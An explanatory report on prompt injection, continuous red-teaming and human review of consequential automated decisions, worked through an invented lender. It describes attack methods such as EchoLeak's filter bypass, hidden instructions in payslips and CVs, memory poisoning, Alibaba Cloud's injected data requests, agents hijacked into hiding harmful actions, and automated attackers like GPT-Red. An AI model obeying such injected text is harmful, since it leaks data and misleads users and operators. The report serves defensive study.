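# Continuous Red-Teaming Against Prompt Injection and Human Review of Consequential Automated Decisions

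## Prompt injection and consequential decisions: the basics

Companies already use continuous red-teaming and human review as safeguards for AI systems. In continuous red-teaming, an organisation repeatedly attacks its own system to find weaknesses before outsiders do. One weakness specific to systems built on language models is prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In human review, a person examines a decision that software has made or proposed, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account, and has the authority and information to change it. Both safeguards are useful to a company whose software reads documents from strangers and makes decisions that matter to people.

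### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in any passage. It produces sentences by repeating this prediction. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so that a request to summarise a letter produces a summary rather than another letter.

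An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading email, browsing, running code or making payments. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a loop in which surrounding software performs the action the model's output calls for and feeds the result back to the model as further input.

Prompt injection starts with the model's input, which combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the documents to work on and any tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Engineers have already solved a similar problem with databases. Many websites query their databases using a language called SQL, and a careless programmer may paste a visitor's input straight into the query. If the visitor types a command where a name should go, the database runs the command. Engineers prevent this by sending the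 query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input.

Nobody has found a way to build the same separation into a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. The post concludes that engineers may never fully fix prompt injection in the way they fixed SQL injection.

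Developers use markers to label each part of the stream as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this ranking as an instruction hierarchy. When two instructions conflict, the model should obey the one from the more privileged source. The model may use a web page that arrives as a tool result to inform its answer, but it should never follow instructions in the page. However, the labels are also tokens in the same stream, and only training makes the model act on them.

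In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the labels can be. They built probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations and estimate which source the model has assigned to a piece of text. To train the probes, they wrapped identical passages in different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of a label. They then ran an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that the style of the writing outweighed the labels. The passages containing the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when they deleted every label and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. In that last case, the probability of "user" for those passages was just 2%.

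Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues saw the success rate rise from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. That is a correlation, but they also changed the style directly. When they reworded one kind of attack to keep its argument but no longer imitate the model's reasoning, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. So a model can give text in a document the authority of a user largely because it sounds like a user.

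### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence itself asked for some other output, and GPT-3 produced that output instead. It did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) chose the name by analogy with SQL injection and hoped for the same remedy, an interface that takes instructions and data separately. In an update the following April, Willison wrote that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then built.

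A prompt injection is direct when the user types it in, and indirect when it sits in material the system reads, such as a document or web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of it. Their central observation was that an attacker no longer needs access to the system and can instead leave text where the system will later pick it up. Their taxonomy of possible harms includes data theft, fraud, malware, loss of service and manipulated content, such as a model giving its user a false summary of a document. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on applications they had built for the purpose.

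Direct and indirect attacks also differ in who is harmed. In a direct attack the user is the attacker, but NIST points out that an indirect attack comes from a third party and the user is often the victim.

A harmless case from June 2024 shows the indirect mechanism without an attacker. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running series of posts, describes a demonstration chatbot that somebody built to answer questions from the manual for one of Willison's programs. For each question, the chatbot's software searched the manual for the closest passages and pasted them into the prompt. Somebody asked about the meaning of life, which the manual doesn't cover. This type of search always returns its best match, which in this case was a usage example in which a model plays a witty gerbil. The example was meant to inform readers of the manual, but the model followed it as an instruction and answered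 as a gerbil.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. According to Willison, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. NIST instead groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks". The two overlap because a jailbreaking technique can help an injection succeed.

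The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection still matters to anyone buying protection. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects. It could miss an injected request to forward last month's sales figures, or a line in a loan application asking for the applicant to be described as reliable, because neither contains a forbidden subject.

### Red-teaming once and red-teaming continuously

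Red-teaming means making authorised attacks on one's own system to find weaknesses before others do. To test for indirect injection, testers generally pick a harm, such as a false summary, write text intended to cause it, and place that text somewhere an outsider could. They then run the system on an ordinary task, check whether the harm occurred, and revise the text if it did not.

A test before launch covers one version of the system and the attacks known at the time. NIST warns that such a result holds only for a particular moment, because new attacks appear and models change, and it recommends continuing to evaluate after deployment. The application around the model also changes. After a supplier updates the model or an engineer connects a new source of documents, the earlier result may not apply to the current system.

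Continuous red-teaming repeats attacks on a system throughout its life, on a schedule and after each relevant change, and keeps the findings as tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes Google's version. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers it pays for discoveries, and public reports. Its staff reproduce and catalogue each attack. Software then generates variants, which Google runs against products such as Gmail with and without a given defence to see what that defence contributes.

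A launch test can miss some prompt injection attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that two months after releasing Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, the company shipped a security update because its automated attacker had found a new class of injections.

The companies are describing their own products, so their claims of improvement call for some caution. Their admissions are easier to trust because they gain little by making them. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve it. By July 2026, OpenAI had used trained attackers in building every production model since GPT-5.2, but Wallace and colleagues still described robustness as far from solved.

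### Consequential decisions and their two kinds of error

A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan or closing an account. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually doesn't count. A decision is solely automated if no person has real influence on the outcome, even if an employee formally signs it off. The legal definitions of these terms vary.

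Most automated decisions in credit and fraud come from statistical models, which are much older than language models and have a simpler purpose. Such a model learns from past cases and turns the facts of a new one into a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The company sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a refusal or a block. A false positive occurs when the company refuses someone who would have repaid or blocks an honest payment. A false negative occurs when it grants a loan that the borrower does not repay or lets a fraudulent payment through. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

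Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a model checks 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest payments, or 999. Of the 1,089 payments it flags, only about one in twelve is fraudulent.

In credit, a lender finds out about its false negatives when those borrowers stop paying, but it seldom learns of its false positives, because applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay. It can therefore turn away good customers for years without any sign of the error in its loan book.

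### A lender with three models

An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It makes personal loans, runs current accounts and uses three models.

The first is a language model that reads the payslips, bank statements and letters that applicants upload. It writes a one-page case summary and copies a few figures, including monthly income, into a form. It is also a limited agent, since it can look up an applicant's record and send an email asking for a missing document. The second is a statistical model that scores the risk of default using the numbers in the form and a credit bureau's records of debts and repayments. The score decides most applications, and loan officers, who see the case summary, decide the rest. The third is a payment-fraud model that checks each payment from a current account and can block it or freeze the account.

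| Part of the system | What it takes in | Can injected text in an applicant's document reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Uploaded documents | Yes, directly |
| Default-risk model | Numbers from the form and the credit bureau | Only through a falsified field in the form |
| Payment-fraud model | Amount, time, device and recipient, recorded by the payment system | No |

David C illustrates indirect injection with a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV that software will score. A loan applicant could do the same with a payslip. The hidden line might bias the summary in the applicant's favour, or lead the language model to enter a monthly income of 5,100 when the payslip shows 2,100.

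The default-risk model cannot obey a sentence, because it takes in only numbers. It would compute a perfectly correct score from the wrong income. The bureau's figures would stay accurate, since the language model never handles them. (An applicant who simply forges the payslip gets the same false number into the form. That is ordinary document fraud, and no defence against injection will stop it.)

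The payment-fraud model takes no input from the language model or from any document, so it is immune to prompt injection. A thief can still try to fool it by making a theft resemble the customer's usual spending, but that is a different kind of attack because it involves no instructions. The model would lose its immunity if an engineer added a "suspicious customer" flag drawn from the language model's summaries. The last row of the table would then be wrong, and the lender would have a reason to test again.

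Red-teaming for injection would cover the first row and the route from there into the second, but it would miss the lender's most ordinary mistakes. For example, a nurse who has just moved from abroad may have no local credit history. The documents are genuine and the language model copies every figure correctly, but the default-risk model still gives a poor score because its training data included few similar borrowers. Similarly, the fraud model may freeze a customer's account after a first large payment to a builder. Neither case involves an attack, so red-teaming would not find the mistake, and a person has to review the case.

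Human review also misses some attacks. Injected text could lead the language model to email one applicant's records to a stranger without affecting the loan decision, so a loan officer checking that decision would see nothing wrong. Injection can also mislead the officer through the model's summaries. Greshake and colleagues warned that people may rely too much on a model's confident summaries, especially when the source is long or otherwise hard to check. If injected text has altered the summary of a payslip, a loan officer who reads only the summary won't see what changed.

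## Where hostile text enters a system and what it has done

Before the lender tests whether a payslip could mislead its language model, it needs to know where else text from outsiders can reach the model. Red teams usually start by listing every source of text that an outsider can write to, then work out what the model can read and do after taking that text in. The model's abilities matter because a hidden sentence that is only a nuisance in a system that writes summaries can cause data theft in one that also sends email.

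### Mapping the entry points

Hostile text can enter through obvious places, such as an upload form or a public inbox, and through others that are easy to miss because nobody in the company thinks of them as input. Gavish notes that instructions can arrive through the tools a model uses as well as through its data, sometimes without the user typing anything. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, an article on research by the security company Forcepoint, lists support tickets, email footers, workplace chat messages, knowledge-base articles, web pages and PDFs. Images can also carry hostile text, since many models can read words in a picture. Stored memory is another entry point, because an assistant that saves notes can bring text from one session into another.

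Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injected instructions from across the public web. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as programmers' comments and the headers a server sends ahead of the page, so a tester who looks only at the screen would miss them.

The lender's map might look like the table below if the language model also reads applicants' email replies and keeps notes between cases.

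| Entry point | Attacker's aim | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an uploaded payslip or bank statement | Raise the income figure in the form, or flatter the summary | The lender grants a loan that the applicant cannot repay |
| Photograph of an identity document | Have the summary describe a mismatched name as already checked | A thief borrows in someone else's name |
| Applicant's reply to a request for a missing document | Make the model look up another applicant and email the record | A stranger receives a customer's financial records |
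| Notes saved from an earlier application | Plant a false rule, such as that a certain employer needs no checking | The error spreads to many later applications |
| Answer from an outside service, such as a company register | Learn the model's instructions and tools | The attacker uses them to plan a better attack |
| Employer's website, if the lender adds web search | Make an invented employer look genuine | Several applicants borrow against jobs that do not exist |

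Each row gives the red team at least one test. If an engineer connects a new register of companies, the lender has a new row with no test results.

### Three conditions for stealing data

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the model follows it by collecting the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if any condition is missing. The lender's language model meets all three, since it can look up applicants' records, reads uploads from strangers, and sends email.

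The outgoing channel can be hard to recognise. Many chat programs load images automatically when they display a model's answer. To load an image, the program sends a request to the web address where the image is stored. If the model puts a customer's account number in that address, the request delivers the number to whoever runs the server. An engineer who has never given the model an email tool might believe it cannot send anything.

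Willison's conditions only describe data theft. An applicant who wants the model to enter a higher income on the form needs no private data and no outgoing channel. Removing the email tool would stop the model from mailing out records, but a payslip could still mislead it about the applicant's salary. A lender that checks only for the three conditions will miss this attack, which is the one its customers have the most reason to try.

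### What researchers have demonstrated

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known demonstration of theft through an image address. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files to answer employees' questions. The researchers sent an employee an email containing instructions, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model put internal data into an image address.

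The researchers got past two defences that should have stopped this. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as if addressing the human recipient. The program also loaded images only from approved addresses, so they routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

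SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a more recent demonstration that went beyond theft. In March 2026, the security company Rein tested a large retailer's assistant, and its researchers say they ended up running their own code on the retailer's systems. The assistant's product comparisons drew on outside websites, so the researchers could feed it a page of their own. The retailer filtered chat messages to keep them about shopping but filtered the ordinary search field less strictly, so the researchers mainly used the search field. They accessed no customer data beyond their own test session. Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March, but the retailer had not fixed them when Rein published its account on 16 July. Outsiders cannot check the story because Rein withheld the retailer's name, but the difference in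 filtering is a good reason to give chat and search separate rows on a map.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days of July, the month Rein's report came out. One of them, at Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold found that any other browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant never checked whether a click was real, so the remedy is to add that check. The attacker supplied no text for the model to obey, so this was not prompt injection, and a map of text sources alone would have missed it.

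Forcepoint researchers showed that a web page can plant false information in an assistant's memory. They built a page that looked like official advice on emergency travel bookings and hid extra text in it. A travel assistant used a separate tool to download the page. Another program then extracted all the text, visible and hidden, and passed it to the model, which saved the false information as a useful fact. When someone later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the researchers' fake provider. ITPro reports that the harm can surface months after the visit, when nobody would connect it to a web page. Forcepoint proposes scoring each memory for risk before saving it, and rejecting, quarantining or asking the user about the doubtful ones.

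The extraction step may have made that attack easier. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections from real web pages on 13 models in 5,200 trials, asking the models to summarise each page. When the models received plain extracted text, they complied in up to 8% of trials, and the smaller models complied most often. When the input preserved the structure of the page, compliance dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Extraction removes the signs that a passage came from a comment or an invisible box. The lender's software loses similar signs from a PDF payslip if it passes only the extracted text to the model.

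### What attackers have tried

Researchers choose their targets and keep trying until something works, so their successes are weak evidence of how often real attackers try or succeed. The clearest case of a real attacker targeting an automated decision comes from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers hid instructions in the page to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. They made 24 separate attempts on the page, using zero-size text, text in the background colour, several languages and text that a script assembled after the page loaded. If a filter caught some of these, others might still get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

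Other pages were designed to get money directly. Unit 42 found two websites with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes similar findings by Forcepoint, including one text that appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test of which AI systems would respond. Neither report shows an agent making a payment.

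Attempts like these are still a small share of the prompt injections on the web. In April 2026, Google reported that a search of an archive of the public web had found mostly pranks, efforts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away, along with a few crude attempts at data theft. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase may be from a very small base.

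Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion pages from the same archive and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676, or roughly one page in 124,000. With two other sources, they collected 15,387 instructions in all. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 48 promoted a job candidate. Both teams searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, so they would have missed attacks worded more like EchoLeak. They also could not search private email or uploaded documents, where a lender's attackers would put their instructions.

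Criminals now sell tools for attacking through those channels. *Notes from Underground*, a summer 2026 report on closed criminal forums by the email-security company Proofpoint, describes subscription tools, starting at about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains a command to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. Proofpoint ran it through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and none of them flagged it. This is unsurprising, because antivirus products look for harmful code and the file contains only a harmful sentence. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would follow the command, because the seller put it in an odd part of the file.

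The calendar tool may be more dangerous because an invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings will then read it. In Proofpoint's example, the seller disguised the instructions as an agenda and directed the assistant to upload the victim's data and then delete the instructions.

Proofpoint shows what these tools produce but identifies no victim, and it has not seen criminals use the technique at scale. It suspects they have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. Interest is growing, though. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way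 of connecting agents to tools, rose by 67%. The figure combines three topics and measures only discussion, so it is weak evidence about attacks.

Injected text can also come from a supplier. In early December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud-computing company, had answered his agent's routine queries with a long block of English instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what the company wanted the agent to send back, including the computer's login name, its public internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools, though the queries needed none of this.

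Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said the developer's agent had made too many requests. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did, although the company has not said whether it received any data. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of misuse. The developer had checked that the responses came through a valid, encrypted connection to the company's own service. Such a connection proves who sent a response, but the instructions in it may still be unsafe to follow. The lender should therefore treat answers from its credit bureau or a company register as untrusted text too, even if it has a contract with the supplier.

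Website owners had already used injection defensively. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 3,100 instructions meant to expose AI visitors and about 4,100 meant to protect content or personal data. An agent that browses widely will therefore encounter many injections from people who do not intend to harm its user, and a system that raises an alarm for each one could make the few harmful ones hard to notice.

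### Text aimed at scores and rankings

Some applicants, though neither hackers nor suppliers, hide text in documents to get a better result. The best measurements of this behaviour come from hiring, where many employers use language models to sort CVs.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far one added sentence moves a candidate in a ranking. They asked a model to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, repeating this 100 times in random order. The sentence they added to one CV gave the candidate no new qualifications. In some runs it was general praise, and in others it was an explicit order to rank the candidate above everyone else.

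When all ten candidates had five years of experience, a CV would start on average midway between fifth and sixth place. On DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, either the sentence of praise or the order raised it by just over four places, nearly to the top. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, praise raised it by only 0.6 places and the order by 2.4.

Baxi and colleagues then mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had five. They conclude that these differences in quality make injection less effective on average. But when a weaker candidate's CV contained the injected instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it by 6.5 places, more than in the pool of equally qualified candidates. If the model would otherwise have ranked the five stronger candidates first, the weaker one would have moved from around eighth place to near first. GPT-4o-mini raised such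 a candidate by 2.6 places.

The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated, because only one candidate can come first. With equally good CVs on DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% of the CVs contained the added sentence. A lender would not have this protection, because it approves everyone who meets a threshold instead of awarding a fixed number of loans in each batch, so one applicant's gain does not cancel another's.

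The lender is also safer because a sentence of praise can affect only its summary, whereas the models in this experiment produced the ranking themselves. To change the default-risk score, an applicant has to make the language model copy a wrong number. The experiment did not measure how easily a model can be made to do that, so the lender would have to test it with its own model and documents.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found deliberately hidden text in 2,030 of them, about 1%. In the data set that covers the longest period, the share was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned to look for hidden text.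 In hireEZ's own matching product, where the researchers know the total number of CVs, the estimated number with hidden text has still grown because people submit more applications.

In over 90% of cases, however, the applicant had hidden only keywords, such as skills or invented experience, which is not prompt injection in the sense of giving a model instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019 to fool simple keyword searches. Going by the reported shares, only about 140 of the CVs, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

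These counts are uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample of the flagged CVs by hand, they estimated that about one in seven was a false positive, often caused by decorative text or fragments left by conversion software. They call their 1% a conservative lower bound, partly because they inspected 100 CVs that their detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But finding none in 100 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among the CVs that passed, and at that rate the detectors would have missed more cases than they caught.

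In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a language model. The report does not show that any paper received a better review because of the instructions.

None of these studies used payslips, bank statements or identity documents, so the lender has to extrapolate from hiring. The results on hidden keywords may be the most useful. An applicant could add a second salary line of 5,100 to a payslip in white text on a white background and leave the visible figure of 2,100 unchanged. The file would contain no instruction, but the language model would receive both figures and might copy the wrong one.

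A general injection filter would probably miss a list of skills hidden in a CV, because it looks for suspicious wording and the list reads like any other part of the CV. Zhang and colleagues tried three of these filters on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. One found 7 of the 100 and another found 5. The third found 87, but it also flagged so many other CVs that fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts was correct.

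Zhang and colleagues had more success by looking for text that a person could not see. One of their detectors checks for tiny letters and for colours that match the background, then uses a language model to assess whether the hiding looks deliberate. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. The other gives a model a picture of each page and the extracted text, and uses it to identify what appears only in the text. It costs over a hundred times as much, but about 93% of its alerts were correct, against 86% for the cheaper detector. At these error rates, the lender should send a flagged payslip to a loan officer instead of refusing the applicant automatically.

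Neither detector would help against text in plain view, which was the most common form in Unit 42's collection of malicious web pages, at 38%. A loan officer who opened the original payslip could spot such text, and would also see that the payslip shows an income of 2,100 while the form lists 5,100.

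## How attacks are found: people, competitions and automated attackers

The lender's map shows where hostile text can enter, but a tester still has to work out what to write. The first attempt usually fails because developers train models to ignore crude injected instructions. Finding an injection that works can take hundreds of attempts, each adjusted to the model's last response. A company can get these attempts from its own staff, outsiders it pays for reports, public competitions, or another language model set up as an attacker.

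### Staff and paid outsiders

In-house testers know the most about the system. At the lender, they can read the language model's standing instructions, put a test payslip through the real upload process and see which figures end up in the form. They also know which failures would be expensive.

Staff testers lack time. Google DeepMind (2025) described manual searching as slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly, and gave this as one reason for building an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues add that human exercises cannot produce enough attacks, or enough variety, to train a model. Staff may also share the assumptions of the engineers who built the system. A tester who believes that a company register only returns company records is unlikely to try attacking through it.

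Outsiders don't share those assumptions, and companies such as Google pay them for what they find. Outsiders can be good at combining weaknesses, as Aim Security's researchers did in EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attacks are also realistic, since they use only the access an outsider has.

That limited access is a problem for the lender, because an outside researcher who hides text in a payslip never sees the summary or the form and so can't tell whether the attack worked. The lender would learn more by giving researchers a test copy with invented applicants and letting them see what the model writes. Some outside testers work for governments. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to find and fix security flaws in agents such as ChatGPT Agent.

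### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A public competition brings in far more people than a company could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran for three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time and succeeded 8,648 times, about once in every 31 attempts.

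The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task, a fixed place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the attacker to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the body of a marketing email in the same inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Other scenarios involved agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen.

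In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final reply, and the full log of an agent's actions is usually too long to check. A program looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios used only the tool-call check, and two used only the reply check.

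These rules exclude harmful actions that the reply revealed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only about half of those. Its published attack success rate is therefore 8.5%, the highest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and its reply passed in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. If nobody at the lender would read the reply closely, the relevant figure is how often the model took the harmful action, whatever its reply said.

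No model resisted every attack. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Much of what the competition found came from a few people. One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the five most widely useful templates, three others were also each written by a single person. A company that hires two or three testers may not get anyone with this skill, but an open competition gives such people a reason to take part.

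Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So a tester learns more from one success against a robust model than from many against a weak one, and a lender that developed its attacks on a cheaper model could end up with attacks that don't work on the model it uses.

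The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could keep adding to the total by changing a few words in a winning template, which makes the growth less alarming.

Participants also saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. However, the rules prevented participants from building up an attack over several exchanges or looking for other places to inject text, because the organisers had already chosen where it would go.

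A lender cannot put its own application system into a public contest, but it can use what the organisers released: the software for running the scenarios, and 95 attacks that had succeeded against the Qwen model. None of those attacks worked on any of the closed models, so they are a weak test for a lender that uses one.

### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker is a language model that writes injections, tries them on a target and uses the results to write better ones. At the lender, a search might run like this:

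1. The tester chooses an ordinary task, such as summarising an application with one payslip and two bank statements.
2. The tester picks an insertion point and a goal, for example a line of text on the payslip that makes the model enter a monthly income of 5,100 instead of 2,100.
3. The attacking model proposes some text.
4. Software inserts the text and runs the lender's language model on the task.
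5. The attacking model reads what happened, including the tool calls, the form and the summary.
6. It revises the text and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts.
7. A final check confirms that the attack changed only what a real applicant controls. The payslip qualifies, but the credit bureau's answer and the lender's own instructions do not.

Wallace and colleagues compared two ways for an attacking model to use a fixed number of queries to a target. The model either made independent attempts and kept the best, or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Revising attempts in this second way broke more of the test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

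An attacker learns little from a failed attempt if it sees only that the attempt failed. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a method that scores how far the agent got through the steps the attacker wanted. For example, if the aim is to divert a payment, an attempt earns partial credit when the agent looks up the attacker's account but doesn't send the money, and the attacker can build on that attempt. In tests on a simulated workplace chat system, the method succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for the best automated rival. The tester must write out the harmful sequence of steps in advance, which a company's own staff can do more easily than an outsider.

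In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker of this kind for its Atlas browser, the one that found a new class of injections and prompted a security update. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and repeated the process several times before submitting a final version.

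OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so only its own attacker can see why the agent hesitated as well as what it did. This speeds up the search for attacks, and the results stay realistic because the finished injection still has to work as plain text in an email or on a web page.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. Later the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also says the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. It does not say how many, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker added.

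### GPT-Red: training the attacker against its targets

An attacker trained against a fixed target has little incentive to look for other attacks once it finds one that works, and its main skill becomes useless when the developer fixes the flaw. OpenAI's next system, GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, addresses this by training the attacker at the same time as its targets, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders.

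GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Each round of training begins with one of the defenders and an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program. The software selects a place where an outsider could plausibly put text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the web page, email or file it will alter.

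GPT-Red then has two tools. One is a computer terminal, where it can write drafts to files, edit them and run programs that generate variations. The other submits a draft to the defender and returns the result, often with the probability the defender assigned to each token. GPT-Red learned to use these tools systematically. In a practice task where the defender was guarding a secret PIN, GPT-Red repeatedly narrowed the range of possible numbers until only one was left.

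When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the software discards the trial runs, inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and reaches its goal. In the indirect attacks, the defender earns a reward if it ignores the injected instructions and finishes the user's task. Neither earns a reward if the injection only confuses the defender, so that it neither leaks the key nor fixes the program. The defender has to finish the task because a model that refused to read any web page would be very hard to hijack but useless.

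An attacker that earns rewards will take any shortcut the rules allow, and the easiest is to change something that no outsider could touch. GPT-Red may therefore alter only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it may not edit the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. Some tasks also limit the length of the text or require it to match the tool's normal output format. Programs and language models check these rules, and an attack that breaks one is invalid and earns nothing. Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective based on examples they looked at, but they give no error rate.

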